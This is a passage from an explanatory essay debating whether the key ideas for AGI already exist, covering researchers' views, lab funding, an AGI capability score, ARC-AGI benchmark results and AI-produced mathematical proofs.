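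Sutskever and Patel also discussed how much computing power a new idea needs. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet used two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people accepted the Transformer only after it had kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Gundlach and colleagues share the concern that an idea that works well only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so a poorly funded laboratory may invent the next Transformer and not recognize it.

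Investors are nevertheless funding companies that say they will take a different route. Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, whose executive chairman is LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026), which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced an investment in SSI that press reports put at $5 billion. According to PitchBook data cited in a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI had already raised $7 billion before this deal, which would bring the total to about $12 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives the same two figures but leaves it unclear whether they overlap.

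These sums are huge for companies with so little to sell, but small next to what the leading laboratories spend. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone in 2025. Nvidia's investment is weak evidence that SSI has found something, since Globes expects much of the money to return to Nvidia through chip purchases. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI plans to use the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. In the interview eight months earlier, Sutskever said SSI already had enough computing power to prove its ideas.

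## Why do some researchers think the main ideas are already known?

Sutskever's bet will succeed only if an important idea is still missing. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said there may not be one.

### Who holds this view, and how strongly

In a January 2025 blog post quoted by TIME, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company was now "confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term. He also said he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI can confidently build AGI*. He didn't publish a method for building it.

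Altman's claims have since become both bolder and vaguer. In August 2026 he promised AGI by the end of the year, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). About a week later he told a podcast that AGI was "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026) in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. His promise is hard to check if he considers the term irrelevant.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given more of an argument, part of which is extrapolation. As quoted in *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, he said that if you "eyeball the rate" at which abilities are increasing, it looks as though AI will get there by 2026 or 2027. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. By this he means AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually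 and can do the digital work that people do. His hunch, which he put at about 50/50, was that it would take only one to three years. He said existing methods "may just be enough", but he wasn't sure, and he denied that AI was basically at AGI already. His main technical doubt was about tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind holds a weaker version of this view. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" and put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50% (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The gaps he named included learning from a few examples, learning continually and planning.

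All three men run organizations that raise or spend huge sums based on such forecasts, so their reasons are better evidence than their confidence.

### General methods and computing power

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a task into their programs. This helped at first, but the programs later lost to general methods, mainly search and learning, that could use more computing power. In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game. The histories of speech recognition and Cyc fit the same pattern.

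Amodei had reached a similar conclusion in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things count: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. Such objectives include predicting the next word and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning. He told Patel that reinforcement learning now improves as steadily as pretraining did. On competition mathematics, for example, each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points to the score.

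Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at MIRI, thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from Sutton. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he accepts that general methods beat hand-built knowledge but points out that somebody still has to invent them. The Transformer and the LSTM are both general learning methods, and the Transformer performs much better, which supports his point.

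Amodei could reply that the necessary methods now exist, though Sutton himself doubts that LLMs are the right ones. Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Amodei, arguing that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered that the aim isn't to teach each skill separately. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of writing and generalized poorly, but GPT-2 began to generalize after training on a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize too as the range of tasks widens. He admitted that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people learn from far fewer. He guessed that this doesn't matter, because a model starts from random weights and pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gave the human brain.

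Carl Shulman, another researcher, argues that developers are passing quickly through the levels of computing power at which AGI might become possible, because they have been increasing computing power about four times as fast as they did for most of AI's history. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument works only if every necessary input is growing. He says the number of people thinking originally about intelligence has grown much less, and that extra researchers speed things up very little when each insight depends on the one before it. Shulman adds that with enough computing power, researchers could eventually find AGI by rerunning something like evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but he expects the first attempts to produce nothing interesting and thinks that making them work would take new ideas.

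### Nothing seems to be in the way

Some people expect AGI soon without having a design in mind. They reason that researchers have removed the obvious obstacles that held back earlier systems, so AGI could now arrive at any time.

Benson-Tilsen answers that a bridge needs more than a lack of obstacles to stay up. Someone has to arrange the steel correctly, and almost every other arrangement falls down. Similarly, most computer programs don't keep gaining abilities, and he thinks building one that does will take some real science and engineering.

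Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objected that things that grow are different, since farmers improved their cattle for thousands of years by choosing which animals to breed, without knowing any genetics. Benson-Tilsen grants this but says that breeders were choosing among functioning animals that evolution had already produced, and that AI developers have nothing comparable to select from. If they were modifying detailed copies of human brains, he would expect AGI considerably sooner.

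Kokotajlo's comparison looks better now than it did when Benson-Tilsen answered it. A pretrained network already contains much that works, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of its behaviours succeed, which is a lot like breeding. The disagreement is then about what the pretrained network contains. Benson-Tilsen thinks it holds mostly the written results of human thought and little of the process that produced them.

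In a market version of the argument, somebody is bound to build AGI, unless it's impossible, because so many people are trying. Benson-Tilsen calls it an accounting mistake to use this argument to show that the ideas are already here. People who do so assume that someone will supply any missing understanding, then conclude that no more is needed.

### Only one thing is missing

Other researchers think AI lacks only one thing. Some say it is memory, while others say it is continual learning or self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself.

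Benson-Tilsen warns that researchers can have some form of a thing without having the powerful form that people imagine. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through self-play, which gave it endless practice of rising difficulty. Children's play is far richer than a board game against oneself, so AlphaZero's success doesn't mean that researchers know how to get all the benefits of self-play.

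An August 2026 experiment with memory illustrates both sides. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without stated rules. Nvidia put new software around the model without changing any weights. One part of the software preserved the model's memory when its context filled up, so that it didn't repeat old mistakes. Another detected signs that the model was repeating itself without making progress and steered it towards a different strategy. 新智元 reports that the combination scored 100% on the public demonstration games. François Chollet objected that this isn't the same as scoring 100% on the benchmark, which uses games that developers haven't seen. Even so, the result shows that simple additions can produce huge gains. But remembering what happened earlier in a game is easy compared with learning a profession.

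Patel objected that his video editors become valuable over about six months, as they learn his tastes and his audience's, while a model that does a passable job on the first day has no comparable way to improve. Amodei replied that training already gives models much broader knowledge than any employee has, and that they also learn from their context, the text they can take into account at one time. He said a million tokens of context can equal days or weeks of human learning. He thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that models could make most of the remaining progress without it. In programming, he said, people rarely complain that a model lacks a year's experience at their company.

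Patel suggested that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack. He also noted that contexts grew from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but had grown much less since, and that models reportedly get worse when the text is very long. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem. At 250 words a minute, a person reads a million words in about 67 hours, far less than the roughly 1,000 hours in six months of full-time work. Much of what an editor learns in those six months is also never written down.

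### Failing and trying again

Abram Demski, who also worked at MIRI, argues that laboratories have shown they can change methods when gains slow down. He gives two examples in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Benson-Tilsen. He doesn't claim that present methods are sufficient.

Pretraining alone has a limit, because a model that imitates human writing won't get much beyond what people write. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had also been trained on human feedback. People can often recognize a better answer than they could write, so this raised the limit to what people can judge. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Human judgement no longer sets the limit on such tasks, and Demski expected some of the improvement to carry over to other tasks.

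Mateusz, who attended an earlier live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, compared this to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen can name a shortcoming and Demski can suggest a fix, but after enough rounds Demski should expect more shortcomings that nobody has thought of. People who worry about AI safety make the same argument against fixing dangers one at a time.

Demski answers that the two cases differ in whether researchers can try again after a mistake. With a superintelligent system, the first danger they overlook may kill everyone, so they need a solution that covers dangers nobody has foreseen. If a new training method fails, its inventors lose some money and can try another. Capability research is "whack-a-mole with infinite retries", so it doesn't require a theory that anticipates every obstacle. Demski adds that AI only needs to become good enough to speed up AI research, and it could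 then help with the remaining obstacles.

This is a good answer to whether AGI will come, but a weaker one to when. The two changes of method came 22 months apart. If ten more obstacles of that size remained and researchers had to tackle them one at a time, at the same pace, they would need about 18 years. Working on all ten at once might take two or three. Researchers also don't have quite infinite retries, since Demski himself expects the rapid growth in spending on computing power to end by about 2030. And they can only fix shortcomings they notice. They notice low benchmark scores quickly, but an ability that no benchmark measures could stay missing for much longer.

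Benson-Tilsen mainly replies that the fixes so far have been the wrong kind. Systems that do more and more tasks may still lack creativity, and he thinks the ideas needed for it come rarely and after long struggle, however much spare time engineers have. Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge as evidence that deep learning needn't require so much data. In that challenge, researchers trained models on about as much language as a child encounters and reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is a very weak model.

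In 2025 Demski conceded that models made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, in a slightly new way, and that their proofs of new theorems tended to assume the conclusion. He suspected the cause was training models to satisfy the user rather than a fundamental limit. Later progress suggests he was right that the weakness was not fundamental, since within about a year and a half AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

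### A score for what is missing

The worry about unforeseen shortcomings would lose much of its force if someone had a complete list of what AGI requires. The score by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives ten points to each of ten human abilities, is the most serious attempt at one. Adam Khoja, one of its co-authors, then used it to estimate how much research remains. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances into three sizes:

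- "Business-as-usual" research and engineering makes steady improvements with known methods.
- A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.
- A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as pretrained Transformers did.

The table combines the scores with their judgement of each gap.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points | Advance needed |
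|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture | Not discussed |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None | None |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Inferring rules, adapting to feedback | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Images and sound | Business as usual |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything | Standard breakthrough |
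| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Making things up | Business as usual |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, understanding video | Business as usual |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, the sounds within words | Business as usual |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Tasks with images, sound or a mouse | Business as usual |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | | |

Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, Khoja and Hiscott thought 32 could be gained through ordinary research and ten through a single breakthrough in continual learning. They thought that probably none of the gaps needed a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

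Khoja and Hiscott have better evidence for some gaps than for others. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models went from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%, so it was reasonable to expect ordinary progress to close the gap. Models also did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that they had trouble seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them. But on a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still expected routine work to be enough, arguing that general progress tends to improve everything, which is close to the "no blockers" argument. They had no trend to extrapolate for memory either, and based their optimism mainly on the attention it was getting and on Amodei's remark that there were many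 ideas close to existing ones.

### What has changed since, and what the score leaves open

No full score for a 2026 model seems to exist. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the old figures in November. The partial evidence mostly supports Khoja and Hiscott. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems has improved enormously, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. Hallucination has been harder to reduce. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that OpenAI's flagship model of spring 2026 led several benchmarks but still had difficulty recognizing the limits of its knowledge. The year's most spectacular results, which were in mathematics, wouldn't raise the score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in that subject.

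Memory is the hardest score to update because it depends on what testers allow. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when run inside software that lets it work as an agent. However, Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and external search as "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. They suggest that real long-term memory might require a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A system that keeps excellent notes could therefore score close to zero with a strict tester and most of the ten points with a lenient one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the definition for leaving such choices open, along with how to weight and combine the ten abilities. The definition also leaves unclear whether a model must act on its own initiative or only perform well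 when prompted, which matters for office work.

The overall score depends heavily on how the ten separate scores are combined. Adding them lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative. One simple option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 then gets zero overall because its memory score is zero, but a single point for memory would raise the total to about 49 out of 100. Neither method reliably measures the distance to AGI, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

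A more basic problem is that the list may be incomplete. Its makers deliberately left out physical skills such as movement and touch, which is reasonable for a definition of cognitive ability. But Todd suspects that even a score of 100 wouldn't amount to AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. The list's origin is another reason for doubt. Psychologists derived the ten abilities largely by studying how people's test results vary together, which can detect only abilities in which people differ. An ability that all healthy adults have to about the same degree would hardly show up in the statistics, so a machine could lack it and still score 100.

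## Why do others think an essential idea is missing?

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people in which 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question asked only about scaling, so someone who thinks today's laboratories will get there after one more change of training method could also have answered "unlikely". The figure therefore doesn't show that most experts expect to need a new idea, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The respondents volunteered, so they weren't a random sample. About two-thirds worked in universities, where hardly anyone can train a very large model, and all answered before the results of 2026. The survey is fair evidence of what academic researchers believed in early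 2025, but only weak evidence of their views now.

The figure also doesn't show what the respondents thought was missing. Several well-known researchers have been more specific, and their answers differ. Only some of them have described a test, so parts of the last column below are inferences from their arguments. Byrnes, who has barely been mentioned so far, is a physicist who now works on the safety of brain-like AI.

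| Researcher | What current systems lack | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model that predicts, in abstract terms, what the world will do after each possible action | An LLM that copes with unfamiliar physical situations as well as a child does |
| Richard Sutton | Goals, and lifelong learning from the results of one's own actions | A system that starts from human text and then learns on the job better than any system that starts from experience alone |
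| Ilya Sutskever | A principle that lets people generalize reliably from little experience | A model, built with present methods, that learns a new profession from about as much practice as a person needs |
| Demis Hassabis | Several abilities, including continual learning, long-range planning and posing new hypotheses | A model that arrives at something like relativity from what Einstein knew |
| Steven Byrnes | The fairly simple learning algorithm that the human brain uses | LLMs that build up a new science over many years with no new human data |
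| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Several algorithmic ideas behind forming concepts for oneself | A system that develops its own concepts and keeps building on them |

### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun wants a system that predicts the next state of the world, rather than the next word as an LLM does. In his design, one network turns an observation into a short abstract description. A second network uses that description and a proposed action to predict the next description. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions on the second network and picks the one that should end closest to its goal. The descriptions have to be abstract because nobody can predict every detail of a scene, and many details don't matter. A driver, for example, doesn't need to know how each leaf on a roadside tree will move.

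In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released a model of this kind called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and putting down unfamiliar objects in rooms that were new to it. That is impressive for so little robot data, though a toddler can do the same task.

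LeCun's predictions about what LLMs would never do have turned out badly. In a 2022 interview he said that if you push a table, the things on it obviously move too, but that no text explains this, so that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. He also argued that errors pile up as a model writes. If each token has a chance *e* of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, then

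chance that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 0.004% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion only follows if a model can't notice a mistake and go back. Reasoning models routinely do both, and they now reach correct proofs after far more than 1,000 tokens of working.

The ARC-AGI-3 results also challenge LeCun's view. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra built compact models of unfamiliar games, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game and plan moves. So an LLM produced an abstract model of what its actions would do. LeCun could reply that a turn-based game with a handful of coloured shapes is already abstract, so its designers have done the hard work of finding the abstractions. That would be a fair reply, because neither the games nor proofs and programs test whether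 a system can find useful abstractions in a cluttered kitchen.

The results of 2026 therefore do little to weaken claims about robots. Sutskever said in late 2025 that robots could become dexterous through huge amounts of simulated practice, but that it seemed "very out of reach" for a robot to learn a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does. AGI here means matching people at cognitive tasks, so clumsy robots wouldn't rule it out. But their clumsiness would matter a great deal if LeCun is right that thinking depends on what one learns from the physical world.

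In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that without a goal it has no standard for the right thing to do. Reinforcement learning seems to supply both a goal and feedback from real outcomes, since it adjusts the model based on results such as whether its code passes tests. But this learning stops when training stops, and Sutton thinks the world is too large for anyone to prepare a system for everything in advance. He expects systems that learn from experience alone to eventually beat those that start from human text. This has a precedent in Go, where a program that learned only by playing itself beat an earlier one that had started from human games. Outside games, no system that learns from experience alone has come close to the leading LLMs.

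### How much a child learns from

Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme.

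By the age of 13, a child has heard or read at most about 100 million words. The leading companies no longer publish how much text they use to train their models, but Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, its 2025 open model. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the child's 100 million.

This comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. The model has learned things a 13-year-old hasn't, such as contract law and forty programming languages. Children also learn from what they see. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes, roughly as much as all of Qwen3's training text. However, most of what the eyes take in barely changes from one second to the next, and children who are born blind still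 learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

Larger models might narrow the gap, but a crude extrapolation suggests that size alone isn't enough to close it. In his debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski pointed out that larger models generally learn more from the same data. He compared present LLMs to a parrot that has read the whole internet, and suggested that some of their failures may come from having too small a brain. But according to the refitted Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, would have a loss of about 4.0. That corresponds to a typical probability of 1.8% for the correct next token, compared with 13.9% for Chinchilla. The extrapolation is crude because the formula comes from much larger datasets and from models that saw most of their text only once.

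Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning design beat models trained on trillions of words. Entrants who imitated childhood by moving from simple to harder text mostly gained little. Improving the network design and going over the same text many times helped more. The next year, an entry's score was strongly linked to the computing power it used. Children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times, and for 2025 the organizers limited entrants to ten passes over the text.

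BabyLM shows that developers could use more computing power to make up for having less data, which they have had little reason to do while data was plentiful. But its tests mainly cover grammar and simple comprehension. No BabyLM model can write useful software, so Benson-Tilsen still has a good answer to Demski, which is that these models are far worse than large ones.

Some newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned from only about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples in the ones it was trying to solve, and no internet text. The same model scored only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch reached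 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in this year's contest. So neural networks can learn a narrow skill from little data, but it is still unknown whether they can learn a broad one that way.

### Did evolution do the training?

The other common reply is Amodei's, that pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gave the brain.

Evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, though. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, over 2,500 times as much. Genes can't specify the strength of each connection in a brain, but they can specify the brain's general wiring, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. Those may be the things that AI developers haven't got right.

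Sutskever accepts that evolution explains a lot about seeing, hearing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because their visual system could already recognize cars at age five. But our ancestors didn't do algebra or write code. People still learn these from little practice, which suggests to him that they have a better general way of learning, not just useful built-in knowledge. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other things, such as finding their way around or following who did what to whom.

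Sutskever gave one hint of what the better way might involve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. A value function estimates along the way how well the model is doing, as a chess player knows that losing a piece was bad without finishing the game. Sutskever thinks emotions may act as a value function in people. He mentioned a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage, stayed articulate and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks. But he said a value function only makes learning faster, so it isn't the missing principle. He has views on what the principle is but wouldn't discuss them. He also said neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

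His position is also difficult to test because it allows for continued progress. A few days after the interview, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Byrnes, who used to say that LLMs would plateau, now similarly says they may keep improving, as chess engines do, without ever gaining certain abilities. Good benchmark results therefore couldn't refute either of them, but a model that learns something new and substantial as efficiently as a person does could.

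### A test designed to expose the gap

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to measuring this. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version, it described the series as a search for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more such tasks. The organizers expected that scaling alone would not close these gaps.

| Version | Launch | Early results | Latest results |
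|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles | 2019 | 20% in 2020, about 34% in early 2024 | Effectively solved |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | 24 March 2025 | 24% in the 2025 contest | 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without stated rules | 25 March 2026 | Below 1% for every leading model | 81.2% with written notes only, 100% with hidden working carried over |
| ARC-AGI-4: inventing new ideas | Planned for early 2027 | None yet | None yet |

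The history of the first version of ARC-AGI supports the critics up to a point. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores stayed around 34%, so something was missing that scale didn't provide. But the main missing piece turned out to be training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had this working by the end of 2024, and it didn't require a new theory of intelligence or a very different kind of system.

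Models reached high scores on the third version even faster, and part of the original gap came from poor handling of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. The December figures still differ widely between set-ups. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one and 70.3% in the other, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

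These results don't look like the discovery of one essential idea. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest contest systems, which Frieder built around an open model. It ran without internet access and used a single graphics card for the games. Each agent tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices rather than any single component. One could object that the most important ingredient was the pretrained model, which had been trained on more text than any human contestant has read.

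The tests also have to be short, cheap to run and easy to score, which limits what they can detect. ARC Prize has found a new gap each time models closed the old one. The first gap took about five years to close, the second about a year, and the third about six months. If an essential idea is missing, we would expect models to eventually face a version they fail for a long time. ARC-AGI-4 is the next chance to check this.

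### Ideas that nobody had written down

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between having an idea for oneself and copying it. He says a child works out largely alone that some things are for sitting on, and only then attaches the word "chair" to them. People can have an idea for themselves even if others had it first. He thinks LLMs get nearly all their concepts ready-made from text, and that AGI requires the ability to form concepts for itself.

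Demski replied that LLMs can do a little of this. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on examples of an unnamed function's inputs and outputs, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model was attaching a label to ideas it already had, and that this is the less important half of what the child does. His complaint that text holds little of the thinking behind it applies most clearly to mathematics, where people publish the finished proof and almost none of the false starts.

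OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof in October 2026. The result also settles how little room is needed to turn a needle around in any number of dimensions. Human mathematicians had solved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

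The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for combining a square grid of numbers into a single number. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign, which allows shortcuts that make it easy to compute. According to the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

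A day later OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. With that exponent, doubling the width and height of two very large grids of numbers makes multiplying them take about 4.8 times as much work, compared with 8 times for the method taught in schools. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would have meant 4 times as much work.

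These proofs overturn the claim that LLMs can only recombine what people have already worked out, at least in any sense of "recombine" that would be a serious limitation. Every theorem follows from known axioms, and the hard part of mathematics is finding a proof. The last result is especially strong evidence because a system that echoed expert opinion would have favoured the wrong answer. The proofs also weaken Benson-Tilsen's point about false starts. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, including the failed ones, so the process of discovery doesn't have to be in the text. LLMs have also done better in mathematics than Sutskever's comparison to an overtrained student would suggest.

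When a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, Benson-Tilsen thinks people should conclude partly that the machine is more intelligent than they thought and partly that the task required less intelligence than they thought. This is sensible, and chess is a good example. But someone who always draws only the second conclusion could never discover that AGI had arrived. Benson-Tilsen did make a specific forecast in 2025, putting the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, which looks too low now.

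Hassabis's standard is harder to meet. In January 2025 he said he had always wanted to see a system invent its own hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. He noted that a program can play Go better than anyone, but asked whether it could have invented the game. He also listed reasoning, long-term memory, consistency and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones. Reasoning has improved the most since then, but people posed all three of the problems above and decided they were worth solving. Long proofs often introduce new concepts, so the models may have formed some of their own. If a model posed a new question that mathematicians wanted to work on, that would be better evidence.

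### Learning that lasts

Sutton, Sutskever, Hassabis and Byrnes all name continual learning as missing, meaning lasting learning from experience after a system is in use. Sutskever thinks the success of pretraining gave people the wrong picture of AGI, as a finished system that already knows how to do every job, which no human does. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one.

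Byrnes gives the most detailed account of why LLMs might not manage this. He believes human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. The genome is too small to hold anything very complicated, and the same brain design served both early farmers and modern physicists. He concludes that the algorithm is simple and that somebody could discover it, perhaps suddenly. Critics reply that the cortex may do much the same thing as a Transformer, only more efficiently, and that what LLMs lack could lie in older parts of the brain. Genes also shape the brain through a long development, so a small genome doesn't guarantee a simple algorithm.

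Humanity invented language, science and a world economy without training data from outside. Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore, would do anything similar. He accepts that an LLM might come up with a new mathematical concept if everything leading up to it were already known. But the new concept would be in the LLM's context, while most of its knowledge is in its weights, so he doesn't think it could keep building new concepts on earlier ones for years.

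One possible fix is to have the models write up what they learn and train the next generation on it, much as people write textbooks, but Byrnes expects mistakes to get in along with the knowledge. Each generation would then become more confidently wrong. Some mathematics supports this worry. If a model trains on a random sample of its own output, the changes to its weights average out to zero, because nothing could predict that output better than the model already does. Any improvement has to come from something that separates good output from bad. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, so the models might produce a great deal of new mathematics. Such feedback is much scarcer in a job like video editing, where an editor learning a client's taste gets a few vague comments a week.

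Updating a network's weights can make it forget some of what it knew, and can also make it worse at learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. One network got 89% right on early tasks but only 77% by the 2,000th, about as good as a network with a single layer. The researchers largely fixed this by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so LLMs may not have the same problem, and the fix may not work for them if they do.

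For now, developers mostly rely on notes and long contexts, as in Frieder's system, and these work better than the critics expected. Byrnes guessed in early 2026 that a coding model would be worse than he was at using a strange programming language he had spent a year inventing and never published. Fable 5.2's success with Mollick's undocumented keyboard suggests that models can already pass smaller versions of that test. Byrnes also gave the example of someone who packs groceries every day and gradually gets a feel for what goes where, but could not write most of it down for a new colleague. None of the proofs or ARC scores of 2026 required a model to learn a skill like that over months of work, so this part of the critics' argument still stands.

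## Could AI systems find the missing ideas themselves?

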